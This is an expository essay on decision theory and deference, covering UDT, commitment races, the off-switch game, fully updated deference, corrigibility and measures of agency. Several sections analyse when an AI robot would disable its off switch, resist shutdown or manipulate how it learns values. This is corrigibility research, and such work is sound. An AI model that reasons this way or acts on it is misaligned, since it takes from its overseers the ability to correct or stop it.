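A UDT agent uses the evidence wherever Omega's reasoning also uses it. The agent generally behaves as if it had updated, unless its prior gives it a reason not to.

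Mathematical knowledge is harder to handle. Omega could use the parity of a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives odd and even a probability of 1/2 each and wants to be an agent that pays. To pay after calculating the digit, it has to defer to its earlier self, which had done less thinking. *Logical induction*, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it runs. But its early beliefs can be almost anything, as Demski and colleagues note, so an agent that deferred to them would be relying on a very poorly informed earlier self.

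Demski proposed a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs the method for a short time and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy for acting on the better beliefs it will have later. This agent pays Omega over the digit of pi as long as its early beliefs don't already settle the digit. It also copes with a predictor that has less computing power than it does, because it chose its policy early and will predictably take one box. An agent that instead works out exactly what the predictor forecast has every reason to take both boxes, and even the weaker predictor can foresee this.

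The method's success depends on how early the agent chooses its policy. An agent that chooses too early relies on very unreliable beliefs, and one that waits too long already knows what it needed to ignore. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and gives no principle for finding the right moment. The method also fails to solve some of the problems he tried it on.

### Commitment races

Two UDT agents can do each other harm. Suppose Row and Column drive towards each other in the game of Chicken, with these payoffs:

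| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Row waits to see what Column does and then makes the best reply, Column can exploit this by committing to go straight, so that Row swerves and gets 1. Row therefore has a reason to commit before learning anything about Column, and Column has the same reason. If Row's prior gives Column a 60% chance of swerving, going straight is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and swerving is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. If Column has the same prior about Row, both commit to going straight and both get 0. Theorists call this rush to commit a *commitment race*. Even thinking about the other driver can seem dangerous, because Row might conclude that Column will go straight and then feel pressed to swerve.

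In a comment on Soto's essay, Yudkowsky objects to describing an updateless agent as afraid to learn. Such an agent reacts to news in whatever way its past self would have wanted, so the news can't harm it and it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agrees that the agent can learn whatever it likes, but he asks whether its action should depend on what it learns. Greater dependence lets the agent make the best reply but also makes it easier to exploit. He argues that no rule can settle this for every agent, because the answer depends on the agent's prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

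Greater intelligence may not help much either. Soto compares the problem to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which gets no easier as one improves. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more for themselves. He has seen no convincing argument that superintelligent AI systems would converge on beliefs that let them coordinate. The objection seems stronger against UDT as advice for dealing with other UDT agents than as advice for dealing with Omega, which isn't racing to make commitments of its own.

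One commenter proposes that agents should defer to the prior about everything they observe, but update on everything they calculate. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays Omega when Omega flips a real coin. It would refuse to pay if Omega used a digit of pi that the agent had already calculated instead of a coin, and the commenter accepts that loss. Soto replies that nobody has found a sharp distinction between calculation and observation, and that an agent who respects such a distinction can't count on others to respect it.

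## Can a deferring agent be redescribed as a utility maximiser?

A theorist can always describe a soldier who follows an order as maximising expected utility, even if the soldier expects the order to turn out badly and so doesn't seem to be maximising it. The theorist can say that the soldier most wants to follow orders. If following the order has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, then following it maximises the soldier's expected utility.

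Bales (2023) explains in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the same trick works for any behaviour. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has the apple it started with and three pennies fewer. It seems to prefer bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, and no utility function can represent circular preferences. But the theorist can remove the circle by describing the outcomes more finely, as "a banana at time 1", "a carrot at time 2" and "an apple at time 3", and giving each a higher utility than whatever the agent gave up for it. In general, the theorist can give positive utility to everything the agent does and zero to everything it might have done instead.

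A deferring agent can always be redescribed as a utility maximiser. But if every behaviour maximises some utility function, learning that an agent is a maximiser doesn't rule out anything it might do. Savage's axioms do rule out some preferences, though only after someone has decided which consequences count as the same.

Bales concludes that the claim needs limits on which utilities and probabilities a theorist may ascribe. Suppose that the cook who follows the neighbour's advice about the sixth egg has utilities that depend only on eggs and dishes, and that the neighbour is right with probability *a*, whether the egg is good or rotten. Following her advice then has an SEU of 2.8 + 1.8*a*, while ignoring it and using the second dish has an SEU of 3.8, so the cook should follow her only if *a* is above about 0.56. If the cook knows she is right just half the time and still follows her, this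 description of the cook is wrong. The theorist could make it fit by adding a utility of 0.2 for doing what she says, but then the cook's deference explains the utility function instead of the other way round.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that defers although its utilities include no reward for deferring. A robot can carry out an act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, a human overseer either lets it go ahead or presses its off switch. The robot wants whatever is best for the overseer, but isn't sure how good the act would be for her.

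Suppose the act is worth +6 or −4 to her with equal probability, and she knows which. Being switched off is worth 0.

| | Act is worth +6 | Act is worth −4 | Robot's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act immediately** | 6 | −4 | 1 |
| **Switch itself off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Wait for the overseer** | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The robot waits because the overseer will stop the act exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational overseer. If *U* is the value of the act, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

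$$\Delta=\min\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0],\;P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\}$$

The first quantity is the benefit the robot would expect to lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would expect to do by acting immediately. Here they are 3 and 2, so waiting is better by 2. The proof follows the same reasoning as Good's theorem about free information, with the overseer's decision as the information.

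The result depends on the overseer's competence. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting yields 0.5 × 6(1 − *e*) − 0.5 × 4*e*, or 3 − 5*e*, which is more than the 1 from acting immediately only when *e* is below 0.4. If lightning had a 50% chance of tripping the switch, whatever the act was worth, waiting would yield 0.5 and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

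Confidence makes the robot much less tolerant of the overseer's mistakes. If the robot is 99% sure that the act is worth +6, waiting for a perfect overseer is better by only 0.04, so an error rate of 0.7% makes acting immediately the better choice. If the robot is completely sure, any chance of error is enough.

A more realistic overseer makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let her approve an act of value *U* with probability

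$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a higher *β* means a less reliable overseer (the *e* here is the mathematical constant). With a *β* of 4, she approves the good act 82% of the time and stops the bad one 73% of the time, so waiting is worth about 1.9. If the robot's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

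Here *π′* is how quickly the probability of approval rises with the act's value, and *C* is the event that the overseer overrules the robot's best guess. The term after the minus sign is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when her decisions depend more on how good the act is.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot with a fallible overseer will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerating the uncertainty makes it defer more but achieve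 less.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot and the overseer each see only part of the situation, so even a perfectly rational overseer may stop an act that the robot has good reason to think is safe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reports that giving the overseer more information can make the robot less inclined to wait, because the robot's proposal is itself evidence for her.

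In all of these models, the robot defers only because deferring has the highest expected utility. Describing it as a utility maximiser is informative here because it lets us predict when the robot will stop deferring.

### When the agent has finished learning

Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a robot like this will stop deferring sooner or later. Suppose a robot thinks people might ultimately want any one of three things. It would score 10 by pursuing the right one and 0 by pursuing a wrong one. People left to themselves would pursue the right one less effectively and score 6. The robot starts on the one it considers most likely, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It takes this as evidence that it chose wrongly, and now considers the other two equally likely. Pursuing either has an expected score of 5, and letting the programmers switch it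 off has an expected score of 6, so it lets them.

But the robot could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows what they want, and then pursue that. If it expects to identify the right candidate with probability *p*, this is worth 10*p*, which is better than shutdown when *p* is above 0.6. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist the programmers now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their model, where the overseer is the only source of information about the act. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 2.5. A robot that could disable the switch and find out for itself what the act is worth would do better if doing so lowered its payoff by less than 0.5.

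If the robot had an uncertainty that it couldn't resolve by observing people, it would have no reason to let the programmers press the switch, because it would learn nothing from seeing them walk towards it. An uncertainty that nothing can resolve also stops affecting what the robot does. If the act is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 and the robot can never learn which, it will treat the act exactly as it would treat one that was certainly worth 1.

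#### How bad would that be?

If the robot has correctly worked out what people want, it may do no harm by ignoring their mistakes. Defenders of the approach therefore say that the real danger is bad starting assumptions, such as ones that give no probability to what people actually want. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He says we would hardly need the off switch if we could write down assumptions that reliably led to the right values, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to write them.

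Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that is supposed to optimise human preferences. The AI announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and admits that it isn't quite sure what the colour is. Such an AI might ask people about the colour, but it has no reason to ask about the paperclips. I think this is the strongest part of Yudkowsky's case, because an off switch is most useful for correcting mistakes that the designers didn't foresee.

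A commenter on *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that people who shut down a robot will probably restart an improved version rather than carry on without one. If that makes shutdown worth 9 instead of 6, the robot should resist only if it is more than 90% sure of identifying what people want. The commenter adds that people might want a switch that works whatever the robot decides. Other defenders reply that a real robot will never finish learning, so it will always have some reason to listen. Even if so, that reason can become too weak to matter, as it did for the robot that was 99% sure.

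The robot might also fail to defer even when it still has much to learn. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) argues that AI agents might not value learning, and that those that do might not be certain to learn what we actually prefer. Learning what to value also differs from learning facts. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) explains that an agent learning new values already has some, and these can give it a reason to manipulate the process. Armstrong finds a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to possible utility functions, but warns that this may be too restrictive.

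### Agents built to defer

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an *approval-directed agent*, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly if she thought about it at length. If she would rate waiting above acting, the agent waits, even if it is sure that she is wrong about the act. Unlike in the off-switch game, the agent's deference doesn't depend on its uncertainty or her error rate.

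This agent is also a maximiser, of the predicted rating. That description is accurate and not contrived, but we can use it to predict what the agent will do only if we know how the overseer judges actions.

Her judgement can even include a decision theory. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who bases the score on expected utility. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory, and which one determines the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer scores.

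Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. If the overseer uses evidential decision theory (EDT) and scores the choice before anyone opens the boxes, she gives a score of 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) will then take one box, because its choice causes its score. If she uses CDT instead, she gives 1,000 more for taking both boxes, and even an EDT agent will take both. But if she waits until the boxes are open and scores the agent by the money it received, the agent's own theory determines its choice, rather than hers.

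*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* writes deference directly into the utility function of a *corrigible* agent, one that lets people correct it or turn it off. The agent gets separate rewards for complying with commands, keeping the off switch within reach and telling the truth. It maximises utility and defers, whatever information it and the human each have. But this doesn't explain deference as a result of the agent's other goals, because the designer made deference a goal itself. The paper also proves that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent, so an agent can do harm while obeying perfectly or do good while ignoring everyone.

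### Do capable agents have to be maximisers?

Some writers on AI think that an agent built to defer couldn't keep deferring, because it would become an expected utility maximiser as it grew more capable. Their argument relies on *money pumps*, which are series of trades that leave an agent certainly worse off, like the agent that paid three pennies to get its apple back. If every agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory is vulnerable to a money pump, and capable agents avoid money pumps, then capable agents will behave like maximisers.

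Bales rejects every step of this. Expected utility theory, in the version he uses, has four axioms. *Completeness* (the agent can compare all its options), *transitivity* (its preferences don't run in circles) and *independence* (a counterpart of the sure-thing principle) are familiar from Savage. Under the fourth, *continuity*, no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every risk of it, however small, for the sake of something better. Nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. The closest thing is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, a penny to avoid a 0.001% risk, and so on without end, which may be strange but isn't a certain loss.

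Capable agents will not necessarily avoid money pumps either. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet boards like this survive fierce competition. A money pump does no harm unless somebody knows about it and can use it, and a swindler can usually find an easier method, such as lying. Avoiding every money pump also takes computing power that the agent could use for something else. Bales concludes that competition will at most push AI systems towards behaving approximately like maximisers, especially in situations they often meet.

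An agent that deferred to the board by faithfully carrying out its votes would have the board's circular preferences, however intelligent the agent was. It could get rid of them only by sometimes overruling the board.

#### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to get their off switch pressed or to stop it being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Such theorems often assume that an agent's preferences are complete, so Thornley proposes building agents with incomplete preferences.

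Incomplete preferences are ordinary. Somebody might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with the chips to plain mint. No utilities fit these preferences, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, which must differ from each other. Thornley's agent has preferences between lives that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between a shorter life and a longer one, so its preferences are incomplete in the same way.

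Suppose the agent makes 5 paperclips if its overseers shut it down early and 10 if they don't, and an early shutdown is 50% likely. It can reduce that probability to 10% by giving up one paperclip. An ordinary maximiser would do so, because the expected number of paperclips rises from 7.5 to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. It keeps the paperclip, because giving it up would leave 4 instead of 5 if it is shut down early and 9 instead of 10 if it isn't.

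Thornley notes that this agent acts like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown happens. A theorist can redescribe it as a maximiser, but only by ascribing a belief that the agent may know to be false, whereas an LCDT agent would actually have a belief like that. Thornley's agent has no reason to give up anything in order to interfere with the judgement of whoever controls the switch, but it doesn't follow anyone's judgement either.

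Incomplete preferences expose an agent to a kind of money pump. Someone holding mint with chocolate chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they had at the start. The agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, because it makes the agent's choice depend on what it turned down earlier. Thornley replies that a designer only needs this behaviour to be possible. Bales, who is interested in predicting behaviour, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes. For an agent deliberately trained to keep to its plans, Thornley's reply seems sufficient.

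The people an agent defers to may also have incomplete preferences. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the robot in the off-switch game assumes its overseer has a utility function and is only unsure which one. If some of her values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought values could be, the utility function the robot is trying to estimate doesn't exist.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a robot assists a human, and attaches a shutdown instruction to every act. "Non-Archimedean" utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another. An agent that put obeying a shutdown command above any number of paperclips would violate continuity, the one axiom that no money-pump argument supports. Mathematicians have formal models of such agents,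 even ones that also violate completeness, but Bales warns that these models may be of little help in predicting what the agent will do.

### Agents made of parts

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, thinks expected utility theory is the wrong model for a different reason. In 2025 he sketched a theory of *coalitional agency*, in which an agent is a set of parts that have their own goals and beliefs and that compete and bargain with one another. A company is an obvious example, but Ngo thinks individual minds work this way too.

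He asks how Alice and Bob, who each care only about getting as much cake as possible, should merge into one agent. By a theorem of Harsanyi's, if the merged agent is a utility maximiser, its utility must be a weighted average of theirs. Whoever has the higher weight then gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to who gets it, and the slightest incentive could make it give everything to either of them. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin, but a maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results.

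Ngo suggests that they should agree on a procedure instead, preferably one where each does best by following it honestly. "I cut, you choose" is the simplest example. In a more complicated agent, the parts might use something like a prediction market to decide what to believe, an auction to choose plans and a vote to decide what to value. One part could then block a clever plan because plans like it usually fail, even without finding the mistake.

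Commenters defended the weighted average. They argued that if Alice values every slice equally, she should be happy with an agreement that gives all the cake to whichever of them is cheaper to supply, since she would get more cake on average. Ngo replied that such an agreement gives both of them a reason to lie about their costs and gives the loser a reason to break it.

Cole Wyeth, who works on mathematical models of ideal agents, objected more broadly that if every agent consists of smaller agents, the division never ends, and that simple chess programs play well without any parts that bargain. He compares a successful coalition to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms so closely integrated that most people take it for a jellyfish. The better the parts cooperate, he argues, the more the whole looks like an ordinary agent with its own beliefs and goals. Ngo accepts that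 the two descriptions agree in the limit of perfect planning, but thinks even AI systems well beyond human ability will be far from that limit. Wyeth later became less confident that the standard theory of belief is complete, though he still wasn't persuaded by coalitional agency.

Their disagreement is hard to settle while Ngo's theory has so little mathematics, but his example shows a limit of the redescription. If Alice and Bob's merged agent strictly prefers the coin toss, it violates independence, and a theorist can make it a maximiser only by counting "Bob got the cake after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Bob got the cake". "A banana at time 1" redefines the outcome in the same way, although here the added detail is at least something Alice and Bob care about.

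Another commenter thought the coalition was unnecessary, because a single agent can choose to listen to others. The commenter described listening as picking a source of advice, committing to use its output in a certain way before knowing what it will be, and then doing so. This is a good definition of deference, and it makes deference a basic step in deciding, one that most decision theories leave out.

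### Does a maximiser defer to itself?

We could also redescribe a maximiser as a deferring agent. It estimates how good each act is and does the one it rates highest, so we could say that it defers to its own estimate. This redescription is as trivial as calling the soldier a maximiser. An agent that knows its own probabilities always values its own opinions in Dorst and colleagues' sense, because the act it would choose is by definition the one it expects to be best.

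Calling this deference explains more when the estimate comes from a separate part of the agent. In a simple chess program, one part scores positions and another searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer mistakenly enters a pawn's value as 9 instead of 1, the search will give up a rook to win a pawn, because it has no way of checking the scores. Someone who knows this will look for the mistake in the scoring rather than in the search.

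This description also clarifies fully updated deference. Under it, a robot that has finished learning from its overseer still defers, but to its own estimate of what she wants. To keep deferring to her instead, it would have to distrust that estimate even after accounting for every reason to distrust it. Ordinary maximisers can't do this, because once they have used all the evidence, they expect the act they rank highest to be the best one.

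Yudkowsky compares the kind of agent he wants to the man in Damascus, who knows that whichever city he chooses will turn out to be wrong. The agent would have to believe that whatever it concluded about its goal would be wrong, that people would do better without it, and that shutting down was the only way to avoid the mistake. He isn't sure that an agent could reason this way under any existing decision theory.

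## Which description predicts best what agents do?

A theorist can fit either description to past behaviour. Predicting what an agent will do next is harder, and which description predicts best depends partly on how much the person predicting knows.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that something has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it successfully predicts its behavior. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he defines the *intentional stance* as a strategy for predicting a system. An observer ascribes beliefs and desires to the system, works out what a rational agent with them would do, and predicts that the system will do the same. The strategy saves a lot of work. For example, someone playing a chess program can expect it to defend a threatened queen without knowing anything about its code.

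According to Dennett, anything that this strategy predicts well really has beliefs, whatever is inside it. He argues in *The intentional stance* that the strategy reveals an objective pattern, which is there whoever is looking. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in our bodies wouldn't need the strategy to predict what we do, but they would miss this pattern without it. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for shares. But if they didn't see that he wanted the shares, they wouldn't know that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

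Some recent writers put more weight on the observer. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats calling something an agent as a way of compressing a description, which people choose because it helps them predict in some context. *A phylogeny of agents* reports a claim by researchers at Google DeepMind that agency is "frame-dependent", so whether a company counts as an agent depends on where an observer draws its boundaries and which goals they consider. Even so, once an observer has chosen the boundaries and what to predict, some descriptions will predict better than others.

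### Predicting someone who knows more

Suppose Bob thinks that Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as well as he could. He can't predict what she will do without knowing what she knows, but he can predict that she will probably get what she wants. Abram Demski calls this *Vingean agency*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself.

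Suppose Alice wants some cheese, which Bob thinks is equally likely to be on the left or the right. She has had a quick look, and Bob thinks such a look gives the right answer 80% of the time. He therefore thinks she is equally likely to be 80% or 20% confident of "left". His best estimate of her confidence is the average, 50%, which is the same as his own. If she turns left, he should raise his own probability of "left" to 80%.

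Bob uses both descriptions that this report compares. He describes Alice as a maximiser, because he predicts her from her goal, and he defers to her about where the cheese is. He needs to know her goal to defer to her, because if he didn't know whether she was looking for the cheese or avoiding it, he couldn't learn where it is from her turning left.

One objection to using Bob's beliefs in place of Alice's is that Bob may know what Alice believes without being able to use it. For example, Alice may have just invented general relativity, while Bob knows only that she thinks time and space are relative. Demski answers that Bob can believe this too, without understanding it. But he admits that this answer works less well if Alice starts writing unfamiliar mathematics on a whiteboard. None of Bob's own beliefs correspond to the mathematics, so he has to predict her next line from what she has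 written before.

#### How it disappears

Alice's Vingean agency disappears if Bob comes to know enough. This can happen in two quite different ways:

- Bob sees somebody move the cheese from left to right after Alice has looked. He now has to keep track of her belief separately from his own. He predicts that she will turn left, and he learns nothing about the cheese when she does. She is still a maximiser to him, but he no longer defers to her.
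- Bob finds out that Alice always turns towards the stronger smell, and he can measure the smell on each side. He can now calculate her move without considering what she wants or believes, so neither description helps him.

*Relative abstracted agency* divides the range between these extremes into five strategies, according to what the observer relies on:

| Strategy | What the observer relies on | Example |
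|---|---|---|
| **Terminalizing** | The agent's goals | An amateur expects the chess champion Magnus Carlsen to win |
| **Projecting** | The goals and the observer's own ability to plan | A competent player expects the move they would make themselves |
| **Psychologizing** | The agent's particular habits and weaknesses as well | Garry Kasparov gives up material to draw the computer Deep Blue into the kind of position it plays badly |
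| **Mechanizing** | A model of the process inside the agent | People predict a jellyfish |
| **Simulating** | A faithful copy of the agent | Omega predicts whether somebody will pay |

The same essay suggests a way to measure how much a system is an agent to a given observer. Suppose the observer can get the answer to one yes-or-no question, either about the system's goals or about its physical state. The measure is the value of the question about goals divided by the value of the question about physical state. This ratio is below 1 for a rock and should be above 1 for a superintelligent machine. It is hard to calculate because a physical system's goals are presumably part of its physical state, and nobody has given a rule for separating the two kinds of question.

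Players in game theory mostly predict each other by projecting, which means considering what they would do if they had the other's payoffs. Programs that read each other's source code use mechanizing or simulating instead. They don't need to guess what the code is for, which may explain why "conditional follower" described FairBot better than "maximiser" did.

Demski also uses Vingean agency to explain why expected utility theory is of so little use for predicting what agents will do. Savage's theorem starts from all of an agent's preferences, including preferences between acts it will never be offered, so a theorist who can apply it has nothing left to predict. Real observers have to predict a choice they haven't seen from a rough idea of what the agent wants.

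### Putting a number on it

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much knowing an agent's goal helps to predict its behavior. In one example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is equally likely to be in either square, and the mouse can see where it is. The mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

An observer who knows only the goal can't tell how competent the mouse is. The observer therefore assumes that it chooses each act *d* with probability

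$$P(d)=\frac{e^{\beta\,EU(d)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,EU(d')}}$$

where *EU*(*d*) is the act's expected utility. When *β* is 0 the mouse moves at random, and when *β* is very large it always takes the best act. The observer picks the *β* that fits best, which here makes the predicted chance of reaching the cheese 80%.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for an observer who guesses at random. Here it is (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. Although 0.19 is a modest score, 20 such moves would typically favour the goal over chance by almost 50 to 1.

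Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, which is sensible because the unit of utility is arbitrary. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, since knowing about the cheese is equally useful for predicting both.

If the observer doesn't know the agent's goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of possible utility functions. The class has to be limited. If it included utility functions that value the movements themselves, any regular behaviour would get a high score, for the same reason that a theorist can call any agent a maximiser.

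Comparing the mouse with random movement is also a weak test. Suppose the cheese is always on the left and the mouse always goes left. The mouse gets the full 0.69, but so would a clockwork mouse that can only turn left, and we can only tell the two apart by moving the cheese.

### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base their definition of an agent on experiments of this kind. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

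Their mouse stands on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. Experimenters can then change the set-up and let the mouse learn from repeated trials:

1. They put the cheese on the left 90% of the time. The mouse starts going left, so its behaviour depends on where the cheese is.
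2. They put the cheese back and make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time. The mouse goes left again, this time in order to end up on the right.
3. They give out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such experiments finds exactly the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally after every change, which isn't true of real mice and people. MacDermott and colleagues point out that someone must also first label by hand which variables are events and which are the rules behind them. The procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' score comes in degrees.

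Whether something counts as an agent depends on how much of the system the experimenter includes. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Similarly, a program that has finished learning by trial and error usually isn't an agent by this definition, but the training process is. FairBot and the player who submits it differ in the same way.

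The same kind of experiment could distinguish following from maximising. Suppose the soldier who follows a bad order learns that following it has become even more harmful, but the officer doesn't know this and the order stands. If the soldier still obeys, he is responding to the officer's judgement rather than to the effects of his act, whereas if he stops, he was weighing those effects. We can't tell which he is doing by watching him obey ordinary orders, because a good officer usually orders the act with the best effects.

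### How people read each other

People seem to take the intentional stance without training. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck. There are three kinds of truck, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spaces, and a building hides one of the spaces from the student. In one animation the student passes a Korean truck, walks round the building, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building.

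Baker and his co-authors explain such judgements as *inverse planning*. The viewer considers how a rational planner would walk under each combination of beliefs and desires, and then applies Bayes's theorem:

$$P(\text{beliefs, desires}\mid\text{path})\propto P(\text{path}\mid\text{beliefs, desires})\,P(\text{beliefs, desires})$$

The model's answers correlated at 0.90 with people's ratings of the student's desires and at 0.76 with their ratings of his beliefs. A version in which the student already knew where every truck was did much worse, especially on beliefs. The viewers could see the whole map but the student couldn't, so they had to keep his beliefs separate from their own, as Bob does once he has seen somebody move the cheese. The experiment is good evidence that people describe each other as maximisers, but it doesn't show whether they behave like maximisers.

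### Cooperating when the other's move is unknown

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested this in *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992). They had 80 Princeton students play a series of computer games for money, each against a different unseen student. Several of the games were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The same dilemma appeared three times in disguise, once with no information about the other player's move, once after the student learned that the other player had cooperated, and once after the student learned that the other player had defected.

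| What the player knew | Players who cooperated |
|---|---|
| **The other had defected** | 3% |
| **The other had cooperated** | 16% |
| **Nothing about the other's move** | 37% |

A subjective expected utility (SEU) maximiser who treats the other player's move as a fixed but unknown event can't produce this pattern. The sure-thing principle implies that a player who would defect after learning either move should also defect without knowing the move. The rate of cooperation in the last row should therefore lie between 3% and 16%. In a quarter of the sets of three games, the player defected against both known moves but cooperated when the move was unknown.

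Evidential decision theory (EDT) predicts the direction of the effect, because a player can treat their own cooperation as evidence that the other player cooperates only while the other player's move is unknown. Shafir and Tversky thought that many players reasoned roughly like this without believing that they could influence anyone, and called it "quasi-magical" thinking. In the same paper, they gave students a version of Newcomb's problem with a computer program as the predictor, and 65% took only one box.

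However, a similar effect occurs when there is no other player to correlate with. Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine being offered a cheap holiday in Hawaii just after a hard exam. If they had passed, 54% would buy it, and if they had failed, 57% would. But only 32% would buy it before they knew the result, and 61% would pay $5 to postpone the decision until they knew. Buying the holiday is no evidence about whether they passed. Many people apparently don't work through each possibility separately, much as most players of guessing games stop after a step or two. This explains the Hawaii result and could explain at least part of the cooperation too, so the 37% shouldn't count as evidence for EDT.

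### When maximisers follow the crowd

The next experiment creates situations in which a maximiser should defer to other people's guesses. Urn A holds two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, while urn B holds two marked *b* and one marked *a*. One of the urns is used, with equal probability. People take turns to draw a ball from it in private, put it back, and announce which urn they think it is. Each earns money for a correct guess. The letter on a single ball matches the urn 2/3 of the time.

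1. The first person draws an *a* and says "A".
2. The second person also draws an *a* and says "A". (If it had been a *b*, the evidence would have been balanced. Suppose that people go with their own ball in such cases.)
3. The third person draws a *b*. The two guesses reveal two *a* balls, each of which favours urn A by 2 to 1, while the third person's own ball favours urn B by 2 to 1. The combined odds are 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2 to 1 in favour of A, so the third person should say "A".
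4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said "A" whatever they drew, and so learns nothing from that guess. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third and should also say "A", and so should everyone after them.

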